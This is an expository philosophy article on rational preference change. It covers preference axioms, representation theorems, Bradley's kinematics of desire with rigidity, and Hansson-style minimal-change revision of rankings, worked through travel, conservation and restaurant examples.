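# Rational preference change when an agent revises its picture of the world

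## Preferences at one time and preferences over time

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices ought to fit together. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, usually a single person. Most of the theory is about whether the preferences a person has at one moment cohere with one another and with her beliefs. But preferences often change because a person comes to see the world differently. For example, a conservationist ranks two ways of dealing with a weed, then realises that one of them could release a new pest, and ranks them again. Theories of rational preference change concern the move from the first ranking to the second. Some philosophers and economists think the second ranking must be related to the first in some definite way, while others think each ranking only has to be coherent on its own.

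The conservationist has undergone a *world-model revision*, which is a change in the set of possibilities or the concepts that an agent uses to describe the world. Decision theorists have a much more settled account of the simpler case in which the agent considers the same possibilities as before and changes only how probable it thinks they are.

### Preference orderings

Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff's *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation in which an agent ranks one thing against another within a specified set of alternatives. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. When both hold, the agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ∼ B. The relation ≽ orders the alternatives if it meets two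 conditions.

- Completeness: for any alternatives A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Both completeness and transitivity are disputed. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), doubt that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many theorists therefore require only that an agent could fill any gaps in her preferences without violating another requirement. Critics of transitivity point to comparisons that depend on different features each time. For example, an agent might choose between one pair of cars on speed, the next on safety and the last on beauty. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable when offered to an agent with intransitive preferences, but that leave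 her worse off than if she had refused them all.

Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition identify preferences with patterns of choice, while most philosophers take them to be mental states that explain choices. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli side with the philosophers because they want to know why people change their minds. If "she now prefers B" only redescribes the fact that she now picks B, it cannot explain why she picks it.

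### What a representation theorem establishes

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of alternatives are complete and transitive, a theorist can assign each alternative a number, with higher numbers for preferred alternatives. These numbers show only the order of the alternatives. Evaluating gambles also requires knowing how far apart the alternatives are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to derive these distances from preferences over gambles.

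The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She considers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

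This procedure assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by that prize's probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with two further axioms about preference.

- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one giving B with probability p and the same C otherwise.

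Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A result of this form is called a *representation theorem*. It means that an observer can describe an agent who satisfies the axioms as maximising expected utility, whether or not she calculates anything.

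The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of the scale. If u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Utilities alone therefore do not permit comparisons between people, since our rankings do not determine whether I value Cardiff more than you do. The same reasoning applies to one person at two times. Her ranking on Monday fixes one family of scales and her ranking on Tuesday fixes another, and the theorem gives no way to convert between them.

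In a lottery the probabilities are given, but in real decisions they rarely are. Leonard Savage (1954) dealt with this by separating *states* of the world, which the agent is unsure about, from *outcomes*, which she cares about. An act is a function f that assigns an outcome to every state s, and its value is the sum over states of u(f(s))·P(s). If her preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a unique probability function P and a utility function u that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. However, she must rank every such function, including an "act" that yields a miserable wet walk in dry weather. Richard Jeffrey (1965) instead used propositions for everything, so "it rains" and "I take the umbrella" are the same kind of object. The *desirability* of a proposition p, which measures how much the agent wants it to be true, is a weighted average over the ways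 pᵢ it could be true: Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ)·P(pᵢ | p). Jeffrey's agent need not rank impossible acts, but her preferences usually don't determine a unique probability function.

Savage's and Jeffrey's settings are interchangeable for many purposes, but Strohmaier and Messerli point out that preference change is an exception. Savage's setting represents the utilities of outcomes separately, and a change of taste would show up there. Jeffrey's has a single desirability function that already mixes what the agent wants with what she believes.

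### Monday and Tuesday

Suppose now that the traveller wakes on Tuesday with her ranking reversed. She also has in front of her a ticket that will take her to Cardiff if a coin lands heads and to Amsterdam if it lands tails.

| | Utility on Monday | Utility on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 1 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-toss ticket | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On Monday she would give up the ticket for Bangkok. On Tuesday she would give up Bangkok for the ticket. (The ticket's 0.5 on both days does not show that she values it equally on both, since the zero and unit of each column are arbitrary.)

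Her preferences satisfy every axiom on both Monday and Tuesday, even though Tuesday's relation is the reverse of Monday's, with X ≽ Y on Tuesday exactly when Y ≽ X on Monday. Reversing a relation preserves completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires a lottery between the best and worst of three options that she finds exactly as good as the middle one. Reversal doesn't change indifference, so the same lottery works on Tuesday. For Independence, suppose X ≽ Y on Tuesday. Then Y ≽ X on Monday, so mixing both with the same Z preserves Monday's order, and reversing that order gives the ranking of the mixtures that Independence requires on Tuesday. The result also holds without lotteries. Changing the sign of every utility in Savage's setting, or of every desirability in Jeffrey's, while keeping the probabilities the same, gives numbers that represent the reversed ranking.

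Her preferences for Cardiff over Amsterdam and for Amsterdam over Cardiff would contradict each other only if she held both at once. Each axiom constrains a single preference relation, and she has two relations with different dates. Arguments for the axioms tend to have the same limit. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defends all four axioms with money pumps or closely related arguments, and he holds the agent's preferences constant throughout each decision problem.

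A *synchronic norm* is a requirement on an agent's attitudes at one time, and the four axioms are all of this kind. A *diachronic norm* is a requirement on how attitudes at one time relate to attitudes at another. A well-known candidate for beliefs is conditionalisation, which requires an agent who becomes certain of E to believe any proposition M to the degree she previously believed M on the supposition of E. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, present conditionalisation as the rational *plan* for responding to evidence. A plan made on Monday is an attitude the agent has on Monday, so a requirement to have that plan is still synchronic. Only a requirement to carry it out on Tuesday is diachronic. Their models of choices in sequence also assume that the agent expects her future desires to be continuous with her present ones. That assumption describes what she expects on Monday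 and does not by itself require anything of her on Tuesday.

### Fundamental and derived preferences

The traveller may have reversed her preference simply because she read a forecast of storms over Cardiff. In that case, "a week in Cardiff" was too coarse a description of what she cared about, and her ranking of a dry week in Cardiff, a wet week in Cardiff and the other trips may not have changed.

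A *fundamental preference* does not depend on beliefs about what its objects lead to. A *derived preference* follows from fundamental preferences together with beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of holding a lottery ticket in each hand. You are indifferent between them until you learn that the left one has won, and then you prefer the left one. You wanted a winning ticket all along, so the new preference is derived. In Savage's setting, utilities of outcomes express fundamental preferences and expected utilities of acts express derived ones. Jeffrey's setting does not include this distinction, so a theorist who wants it has to add it.

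New information can change a person's preferences without the new preferences being derived from the old ones. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone she loves and loses her taste for company. Given her old preferences, the news is no reason to dislike parties, but the shock of it changes her fundamental preferences. Because new information can precede both derived and fundamental changes, one has to classify a change by whether the old fundamental preferences and the new beliefs together support the new preference.

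Richard Bradley, a philosopher who has extended Jeffrey's theory to changing attitudes, doubts that any preference is independent of belief. He thinks even a liking for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a finite mind cannot hold an endless chain of preferences, each resting on another, and that a chain which loops back on itself justifies nothing, so some preferences must not rest on others. Their argument makes it plausible that such preferences exist but is less useful for identifying them. They may also differ between people. For example, one believer wants to do good because God commands it, while another wants to obey God because God commands the good.

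### Three sources of change

The conservationist from the opening comes from Steele and Stefánsson, who based her on the fight against prickly pear, an invasive cactus, in Australia in the 1920s. She cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep pulling the plants up by hand. Her credence, or degree of belief, that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.75. For illustration, carrying on as before has a utility of 0, wiping out the cactus has a utility of 1, and a thriving cactus and wasted resources have a utility of −2. Releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25, so she prefers it. Her preference could reverse in at least three ways.

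She might get *new evidence about known possibilities*. In the example, her credence that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.6 given a drought and 0.9 given no drought. If she learns that a drought is coming, the value of releasing the moth falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and she goes back to pulling up plants. She had already listed all the possibilities and assigned utilities to the outcomes. Anyone who knew her Monday attitudes and the forecast could have worked out her Tuesday preference.

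Her *taste* might also change. If she comes to mind wasted resources twice as much, −2 becomes −4, and releasing the moth is now worth 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, although she has learned nothing about moths or weather. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, together with changes in prices, incomes and information, can explain apparent changes of taste such as addiction and fashion. Against this view, Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, in the 2009 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, cite correlations between bodily changes and behaviour, changes in children's favourite activities, and the practice of self-restraint, which makes little sense unless people can alter what motivates them. That evidence does not rule out a fixed-taste model of any one case, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who insists that such a model fits every case.

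The last source is a *revised set of possibilities*. It occurs to the conservationist that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. She had calculated her figure of 0.25 correctly, but from a table that lacked some columns. Conditionalisation cannot add them, because it applies only to propositions in which she already had some positive credence, and she had no attitude at all to this one. She had also assigned no utility to "cactus gone, native plants eaten", though her dislike of pests gives her some basis for doing so. Coming to consider new possibilities in this way is called *awareness growth*. Steele and Stefánsson include both noticing a possibility one had momentarily overlooked and acquiring a concept nobody had before, such as that of the electron in the late nineteenth century. When a new concept replaces an old one, the agent may even lose the terms in which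 she stated her earlier preferences.

In Savage's setting, Strohmaier and Messerli classify both a change in the states, outcomes or acts and a new ranking of the same outcomes as fundamental preference changes. For the present question, the two are better kept separate. The conservationist who starts to mind waste has changed what she wants, whereas the one who thinks of the native plants wants what she always wanted but has discovered that her ranking left out part of the world.

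### The question

Let ≽₁ be an agent's preference ranking before a change and ≽₂ her ranking afterwards, and suppose that each satisfies every synchronic norm, meaning every norm on preferences held at one time. Does any argument show that she is irrational unless ≽₂ stands in some particular relation to ≽₁? If so, what is that relation?

Requiring an agent's preferences to stay the same over time is too strong, since nobody thinks you must stay indifferent between two lottery tickets after learning which one won. A more promising requirement is that fundamental preferences stay fixed while derived preferences change with the evidence. A weaker one lets fundamental preferences change, but only as much as whatever prompted the change makes necessary. When an agent revises her world model, however, her earlier and later preferences, ≽₁ and ≽₂, rank different sets of alternatives, so any such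 requirement must first define what counts as keeping her preferences. Rationality may also require no particular relation between earlier and later preferences, in which case a traveller whose preferences change between Monday and Tuesday could be equally rational on both days.

Whether a preference change is wise, good for the agent or welcome to others is separate from whether it is rational. Heroin can change what a person fundamentally wants, and her friends have good reason to wish it had not. They object to the life she now leads and the things she now wants, and their objection would stand even if no norm linked her old preferences to her new ones. A cruel man who suddenly becomes kind, for no reason he could give, has changed for the better by almost anyone's standards, but if there is a diachronic norm against reversing one's fundamental preferences without a reason, he has violated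 it.

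## Preferences that change because beliefs change

On the simplest account of how ≽₂ should relate to ≽₁, a person's fundamental wants never change, so any difference between the two rankings comes from her circumstances or her information. Dietrich and List (2011) describe standard models of rational choice this way, with no genuine preference change.

### Stable tastes

The best-known defence of fixed tastes is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). It compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When people start buying different things, an economist who takes this view has to keep looking for the cause in prices or incomes, even if it is hard to find.

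People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall attributed this to a change in the listener's tastes. Stigler and Becker suppose instead that the listener wants music *appreciation*, which she produces from her time and a stock of skill that they call consumption capital. Past listening adds to the stock, so an hour of listening now yields more appreciation. She therefore consumes more appreciation, though her utility function is the same as before. In their account of heroin, past use reduces the stock. Successive doses yield less euphoria, and a user who is unwilling to settle for much less euphoria will take more heroin while getting less out of it.

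They treat advertising similarly. An advertisement for jewellery may lead the buyer to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the jewellery will bring her more of the prestige she already wanted, rather than create a desire for jewellery.

Of Stigler and Becker's examples of advertising, music listening and heroin use, only advertising works through information in the ordinary sense. The practised listener has acquired a skill, and the heroin user has lost a capacity for euphoria. Stigler and Becker are often credited with the idea that apparent changes of taste are really changes of information, but their argument was broader. The philosopher Richard Bradley has examined their view under the name "Becker's thesis".

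Stigler and Becker say that their hypothesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it helps economists explain. That may be a good reason for an economist to assume stable tastes, but it does not show that someone whose tastes have changed is irrational. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a theorist can explain almost any change in behaviour by positing a change in some unobserved stock. A theorist could say, for example, that the traveller reversed her ranking overnight because her capacity to enjoy Cardiff had run down. That would fit her behaviour, but it would not help anyone decide whether she had a reason to change her mind.

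### How a belief changes a preference

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, asks how preferences should change when beliefs do. A person may learn what an option leads to. Someone who learns that red wine reduces the risk of a heart attack and white wine does not may come to prefer red. A person may also learn about circumstances that the option does not affect. Suppose a father plans to take his children to the park if he gets off work early. A forecast of a dry afternoon makes getting off early more attractive to him, but no more likely.

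In Jeffrey's theory, when a person's preferences change because her beliefs change, her desirabilities change along with her probabilities. The desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be, and something she is already certain of is no news. Jeffrey therefore sets v(T) at 0, where v gives her desirabilities and T is a tautology, a proposition that is true whatever happens. Suppose that an applicant thinks she has an even chance of getting a job, and that getting it has a desirability of 4 and not getting it −4. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, must equal v(T), and it does equal 0. If a phone call raises her credence that she will get the job to 0.9 and the two desirabilities stay the same, the average becomes 3.2, so T would no longer be neutral. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) rejects on these grounds David Lewis's assumption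 that the desirability of a proposition does not vary with its probability.

Bradley preserves the differences between desirabilities by subtracting the same amount k from each, where k is the amount by which the average would otherwise have risen. For the applicant, k is 3.2, so getting the job is now worth 0.8 and not getting it is worth −7.2. These values are still 8 apart, and their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0 again. Bradley calls this the simplest and most natural way of adjusting the figures, but does not claim it is the only one. His reasoning is that hearing how likely each alternative is should not affect how much you prefer one to the other. For example, a lecturer who would much rather teach decision theory than introductory logic should not prefer it any more or less strongly because of a rumour about what the head of department intends.

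Another of Bradley's examples shows how a preference can reverse. A friend may invite him to lunch and serve either takeaway pizza, which he likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely stomach. For illustration, suppose lunch with pizza is worth 4, lunch with lasagne −8 and no lunch 0. If he thinks pizza and lasagne equally likely, lunch is worth −2 and he would rather not be invited. His wife then reminds him that the friend served lasagne last time, which makes him certain of pizza. Lunch is now worth 4 − k and no lunch 0 − k, so he hopes to be invited. He has combined his old desirabilities with his new probabilities, and the constant k doesn't affect the ranking because it is subtracted from both values.

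### The general rule

Bradley also has a more general rule that allows for changes of taste. It uses a *partition*, which is a set of propositions A₁, A₂, … of which exactly one is true. I call each of these propositions a cell. When the agent's attitudes to the cells change, her new desirability for any proposition X is

v*(X) = Σᵢ [v(X ∧ Aᵢ) + v*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] · p*(Aᵢ | X)

where

- v and p are her desirabilities and probabilities before the change, and v* and p* are those after it;
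- v(X ∧ Aᵢ) is the old desirability of X and Aᵢ being true together;
- v*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ) is the amount by which the desirability of the cell Aᵢ has changed;
- p*(Aᵢ | X) is the new probability of Aᵢ on the supposition that X is true;
- Σᵢ means that we add up the results for all the cells.

A companion rule gives the new probabilities: p*(X) = Σᵢ p(X | Aᵢ) · p*(Aᵢ). Jeffrey proposed this rule to extend conditionalisation to cases where the agent becomes more confident of something without becoming certain of it.

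Suppose the traveller is thinking of renting a cottage for a week (X). If she does, she thinks she is equally likely to spend the week alone (A₁) or in company (A₂). The cottage has a desirability of 2 if she is alone and 8 if she has company, so v(X) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5. Her other option is a week with her sister, which is certain to be in company and has a desirability of 4.5, so she prefers the cottage.

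Being alone then starts to bother her more. The desirability of A₁ falls by 2, while that of A₂ and all her probabilities stay the same. The rule gives v*(X) = ½ × (2 − 2) + ½ × (8 + 0) = 4. The week with her sister still has a desirability of 4.5, so she now prefers it, although none of her beliefs has changed.

(These figures are on a scale where T can move. Bradley keeps v(T) fixed, so if A₁ falls, A₂ has to rise. If the traveller was as likely to choose the cottage as her sister, her overall chance of a week alone was ¼, and we restore v(T) by adding ½ to every new figure. The cottage then has 4.5 and her sister 5. The ranking is the same.)

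### Rigidity

In this example the rule takes 2 off every way of spending the week alone, whether in the cottage, a flat in town or a tent. Her ranking of these three relative to one another therefore cannot change.

The general condition concerns *conditional preferences*, which are preferences between two options supposing that some event occurs. Bradley connects them to ordinary preferences. For example, you prefer white wine to red supposing that there is fish for dinner exactly when you prefer white wine with fish to red wine with fish. *Rigidity* requires the agent's preferences conditional on each cell Aᵢ to be the same before and after the change.

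Bradley proves that his rule leads from numbers that represent the old preference ranking to numbers that represent the new one, provided that conditional preferences are rigid and that both rankings satisfy the axioms of Jeffrey's theory and have no upper or lower limit on desirability. This is a representation theorem for a pair of rankings. If rationality requires rigidity, then rigidity is a diachronic norm.

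Bradley's main argument for rigidity is that supposing A is true already takes into account whatever difference A makes to your options, so how strongly you believe A should not further affect how you rank them under that supposition. For example, if you prefer white wine to red on the supposition that dinner is fish, coming to think fish more or less likely should not change that preference.

Bradley does not think this argument is conclusive. It rules out one way conditional preferences might change, but they might also change because conditional *beliefs* do. Suppose you are meeting a friend for dinner and think he will probably be late if he takes the bus. If he does take it, you would rather have a table booked for half past seven than for seven. You then hear that he is going to take the bus. Bradley points out that you might infer that your friend knows something about how reliable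 the bus is, which makes him less likely to be late. Now, on the same supposition that he takes the bus, you prefer seven. A strict Bayesian might answer that your old conditional belief should have allowed for this inference, but people often haven't thought things through that well beforehand.

Philosophers have argued in several ways that conditional beliefs should stay fixed, most commonly with Dutch book strategies, which are plans for offering an agent bets that she finds fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Bradley also cites apparent counterexamples. He says that if these are genuine, his theorem describes the cases to which the rule applies but does not justify using it. Rigidity can also fail because of how an agent learns something. Someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may well form new attitudes that do not follow from the fact that the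 snake is there.

### A rule that fits every change

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, reports a further result from Bradley's later work. For any probabilities and desirabilities before and after a change, there is some partition on which the rule leads from the old ones to the new ones.

The reason is easy to see when there are finitely many possibilities, because they can be divided so finely that each cell is a single possibility described in full. No cell then contains two possibilities to compare, so no conditional preference can change and rigidity holds automatically. If X is true in Aᵢ, then X ∧ Aᵢ is Aᵢ, so v(X ∧ Aᵢ) and −v(Aᵢ) cancel. This leaves v*(X) = Σᵢ v*(Aᵢ) · p*(Aᵢ | X), which is Jeffrey's ordinary averaging formula. Any agent whose new preferences are coherent satisfies it, whatever she preferred before.

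For example, the traveller's reversal of her ranking of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam conforms to the rule if the three cities are the cells. Cardiff's value falls from 1 to 0 and Amsterdam's rises from 0 to 1. For the coin-toss ticket, the rule gives ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (0 + 1) = ½, the same value it had for her on Tuesday.

A requirement to follow the rule on some partition or other therefore forbids nothing, but the rule does constrain an agent once the partition is given. Suppose the partition is being alone or in company, and the woman who used to prefer the cottage alone to the flat alone now prefers the flat alone. She has violated rigidity. One could defend her by using a finer partition and saying that she came to dislike being alone in the countryside in particular. The strength of this defence depends on whether anything other than her new ranking determines the right partition.

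When new information causes the change, it often determines the relevant partition. If you phone your hosts to ask what is for dinner and they say fish, the partition is fish or no fish. If you used to prefer white wine with fish and now prefer red, you cannot give the phone call as your reason. But new information does not always make the partition so clear. Someone told Bradley that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb anyone who disturbs it. This made him more confident that a magpie would attack if it had young, but gave him no reason to change his mind about how likely magpies are to have young. He finds it difficult to identify any proposition he could have conditionalised on to change his beliefs in this way. He can still represent the change using three cells (young and an attack, young and no attack, no young), but he has to work these out from the effect on his beliefs.

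A change of taste may come without any message, and then we can choose the partition only by looking at the new preferences. So the rule constrains changes of belief more tightly than changes of taste. The rule also takes the new desirabilities of the cells as given, a gap that Grüne-Yanoff wants to fill with a principle of changing as little as possible. And it requires an old desirability for every X ∧ Aᵢ, but the conservationist had none for releasing a moth that eats native plants.

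### Choosing what to keep

If an agent should change her preferences as little as possible, we need to decide which of her old preferences matter most. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) examines this choice for an agent who learns that an event has occurred. The theory uses her more trusted old preferences as "reference anchors" for the revision. The main result is that if she anchors on her conditional preferences and on her preferences over constant acts, which in Savage's setting are acts with the same outcome in every state, the only admissible new ranking is the one that Bayesian conditionalisation produces.

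The rough reason is that once the agent is certain that E has occurred, it no longer matters to her what an act would have led to otherwise. Her new ranking of any two acts must therefore match her new ranking of them on the supposition of E. If she also keeps her old ranking on that supposition, it determines all her new preferences between acts. Her preferences over constant acts still give the same ranking of outcomes.

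Other anchors can lead elsewhere. Suppose that Ann and Ben are playing in a tennis final, and that a spectator has the following probabilities.

| | Final indoors | Final outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ann wins | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ben wins | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Ann is the favourite at 0.6, so the spectator prefers a prize that pays if Ann wins to the same prize on Ben. On the supposition that the final is indoors, she prefers the prize on Ben, whose chance is then 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. She then learns that the final will be indoors. If she keeps her conditional preference, she switches to Ben, as a Bayesian would. If she instead anchors on her unconditional preference for the prize on Ann, she has to give up the conditional one. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* finds that anchoring on selected unconditional preferences can produce systematic departures from the Bayesian ranking.

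The result about a unique ranking assumes the anchors. It shows what follows if an agent trusts her conditional preferences most, but not that she ought to. In the tennis case, there is a good argument that the spectator should. She favoured Ann mainly because Ann was likely to win outdoors, and she now knows that the final won't be outdoors. If she still preferred the prize on Ann, she would be keeping a conclusion after losing the reason for it. However, this argument depends on what her preference was based on. A principle of minimal change does not provide it, because she gives up one preference and keeps another either way.

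The choice is harder when an agent's probabilities are imprecise. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026) represents such an agent by a set of probability functions. It shows that the orthodox method, conditionalising each function separately, can require her to drop preferences that a minimal revision could keep.

A standard puzzle illustrates the problem. Someone you trust is about to toss a fair coin, and you know nothing about some unrelated claim, so your probabilities for it range from 0 to 1. Every probability function in your set gives heads a probability of ½, and you are indifferent between a prize on heads and the same prize on tails. The person tosses the coin out of sight and tells you only that it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Each function now gives heads whatever probability it gave the claim. Your probabilities for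 heads have therefore spread from exactly ½ to the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect called *dilation*. You are no longer indifferent between the two prizes, but you have no settled preference for either.

An agent can block dilation by holding fixed her old judgement that heads and tails are equally likely. Many people would want to keep that judgement, since they have learned nothing that favours heads over tails. But it is an unconditional judgement, like the spectator's judgement that Ann was more likely to win, and keeping that one seemed stubborn. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* argues that imprecision can have different sources, which can justify different responses to the same sort of news. If so, an agent needs to know why she had her old ranking, as well as what it was, to tell what to hold fixed.

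## Revising a ranking with as little change as possible

Applying Bradley's rule requires a new desirability for every cell of a partition, but people often start with much less. Grüne-Yanoff describes having fairly extensive preferences about the 23 items on the menu at his favourite lunch spot. One day he realises that he has changed his mind about two of them. To stay consistent, he needs to know what else on the menu he should now rank differently.

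One theory answers this question by revising the ranking itself. Given a single new preference, the revised ranking must be consistent, include that preference, and otherwise be as close as possible to the old ranking. *Conservatism* is the principle that a revision should change no more of the old attitudes than necessary. If rationality requires conservatism, then ≽₂ must be one of the rankings closest to ≽₁ among those that fit whatever prompted the change.

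### Four operations on a ranking

Sven Ove Hansson proposed the theory in 1995. He distinguishes four operations, which a diner choosing between restaurants can illustrate.

- Revision: she acquires a preference. For example, she comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan.
- Contraction: she loses a preference, without necessarily acquiring the opposite one.
- Addition: a new alternative enters the ranking, such as a Danish restaurant that has just opened.
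- Subtraction: an alternative leaves the ranking, perhaps because a restaurant has closed.

Hansson treats more complicated changes as sequences of these four. If the diner discovers the Danish restaurant and likes it best, her change is an addition followed by one or more revisions.

Revision and contraction can both force further changes. Suppose she prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. She cannot lose only her preference for Afghan over Chinese, because the other two preferences imply it by transitivity. She has to lose at least one of those two as well.

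Hansson took the structure of his theory from AGM, a theory of belief revision named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Suppose you believe that every shop on your street closes on Sundays and that today is Sunday, and then you find the bakery on your street open. In AGM theory, you accept that it's open, restore consistency, and give up no more of your old beliefs than you need to. Logic doesn't determine whether you should give up your belief about the shops or your belief about the day, so AGM theorists rank beliefs by *entrenchment*, which is how reluctant you are to give each one up.

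### Three restaurants

Grüne-Yanoff's main example is a diner who ranks Afghan food over Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi over Chinese. After sampling the Afghan and Chinese menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If she still preferred Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, her preferences would form a cycle. Three strict rankings include the new preference.

| New ranking | Pairs she has reversed | Distance from the old ranking |
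|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi ≻ Chinese ≻ Afghan | Afghan–Chinese, Afghan–Bangladeshi | 4 |
| Chinese ≻ Afghan ≻ Bangladeshi | Afghan–Chinese, Bangladeshi–Chinese | 4 |
| Chinese ≻ Bangladeshi ≻ Afghan | all three | 6 |

To find the distance between two rankings, we list the pairwise preferences in each and count those that appear in only one list. Each reversed pair counts twice, since one preference disappears and its opposite appears.

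Requiring minimal change rules out the ranking that reverses all three pairs but leaves the other two possible, one where Afghan has fallen to the bottom and one where Chinese has risen to the top.

If the restaurants are the cells, Bradley's rule allows all three. Grüne-Yanoff calls the Bayesian model unrealistic because a change often starts with one pair rather than with new values for the whole partition. He also objects that the model leaves out an important part of the process, since someone has to work out how one reversal affects the rest of the ranking before using it. He thinks its advice is needlessly ambiguous because it makes no use of how similar the possible new rankings are to the old one.

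### Breaking the tie

Hansson breaks ties with priorities. An experience may loosen the diner's view of some alternatives and leave her view of the others firm. She first compares the possible new rankings by how much they change her preferences among the alternatives she still views firmly, and considers the remaining changes only to break a tie. If the experience loosened only her view of Afghan food, she should keep Bangladeshi over Chinese, so Afghan goes to the bottom. If it loosened only her view of Chinese food, she should keep Afghan over Bangladeshi, so Chinese goes to the top.

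A bad Afghan meal and a superb Chinese one could each lead a diner to prefer Chinese to Afghan, but the first supports ranking the Afghan restaurant lower and the second supports ranking the Chinese restaurant higher. When Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson adapted the AGM framework in 2009, they allowed for this difference by distinguishing a primary input, which is not linguistic, from a secondary input, which is a sentence. In this example, the meal would be the primary input and "Chinese is better than Afghan" the secondary one. The sentence alone doesn't show which restaurant should move in the ranking. Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson also concluded that an input must include information about priorities.

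Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, use a ranking of the old preferences themselves. Suppose the diner cares more about keeping Afghan over Bangladeshi than about keeping Bangladeshi over Chinese. She starts with her new preference, Chinese over Afghan, and adds the old ones back in order of importance, leaving out any that would create a cycle. She ends up ranking Chinese first, Afghan second and Bangladeshi third. If she cares equally about the two old preferences, she gives up both and keeps only the new one.

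Haret and Wallner require the agent's choices to be consistent across different possible revisions, but they leave it to her which old preferences to value more. Suppose she starts with Afghan over Bangladeshi over Chinese over Danish and comes to prefer Danish to Afghan. She has to give up at least one of her three preferences between neighbours, and she gives priority to keeping Afghan over Bangladeshi. If the new information had also confirmed that she prefers Chinese to Danish, she would have to choose between Afghan over Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi over Chinese, and she should again keep the first. Haret and Wallner prove that, with some restrictions on the inputs, a way of revising satisfies their postulates exactly when it can be described as following some ranking of the old preferences.

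This is a representation theorem for ways of revising, but it compares revisions the diner might make from the same starting point, and she will make at most one of them. Its postulates are therefore synchronic, like the requirement to plan to conditionalise.

Giving up both old preferences is an odd result for a conservative theory. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in a paper also called *Preference Change*, reach the same result using a different method. They look for the smallest repairs and keep only what those repairs have in common. In the restaurant case, the two smallest repairs share only the new preference.

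Counting pairs does not rule this out either. The diner has lost three preferences and gained one, so she is at a distance of 4 from her old ranking, the same as the two best repairs. Losing a preference counts as half as big a change as reversing it. An agent could lose every preference she had and still, by this measure, have changed as little as possible.

Hansson's framework can describe a less drastic result. It represents an agent by a set of rankings, and she has a preference only if every ranking in the set includes it. If the set consists of the two best repairs, the diner has no settled preference between Afghan and Bangladeshi or between Bangladeshi and Chinese. But she still prefers either Afghan to Bangladeshi or Bangladeshi to Chinese, because each repair keeps one of these preferences.

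### What counts as a small change

A Bayesian could add a measure of closeness to Bradley's model, and Grüne-Yanoff tries two. One adds up how far each restaurant's desirability moves. Suppose the diner gives her first choice a desirability of 3, her second 2 and her third 1, both before and after the change. If Afghan falls to the bottom, it loses 2 and the other restaurants gain 1 each, for a total of 4. If Chinese rises to the top, it gains 2 and the others lose 1 each, so the total is again 4. If all three pairs reverse, Afghan loses 2, Chinese gains 2 and Bangladeshi stays the same, which also totals 4. All three repairs are therefore equally close on this measure.

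The other measure is the number of alternatives that must change in desirability. It gives the expected answer with three restaurants but can mislead with four. Suppose Danish is at the bottom of the old ranking, and the diner again comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She could move Afghan below everything else. That changes the desirability of only one restaurant, so by this measure it is among the smallest repairs. But it reverses her preference between Afghan and each of the other three, when reversing two pairs would have been enough.

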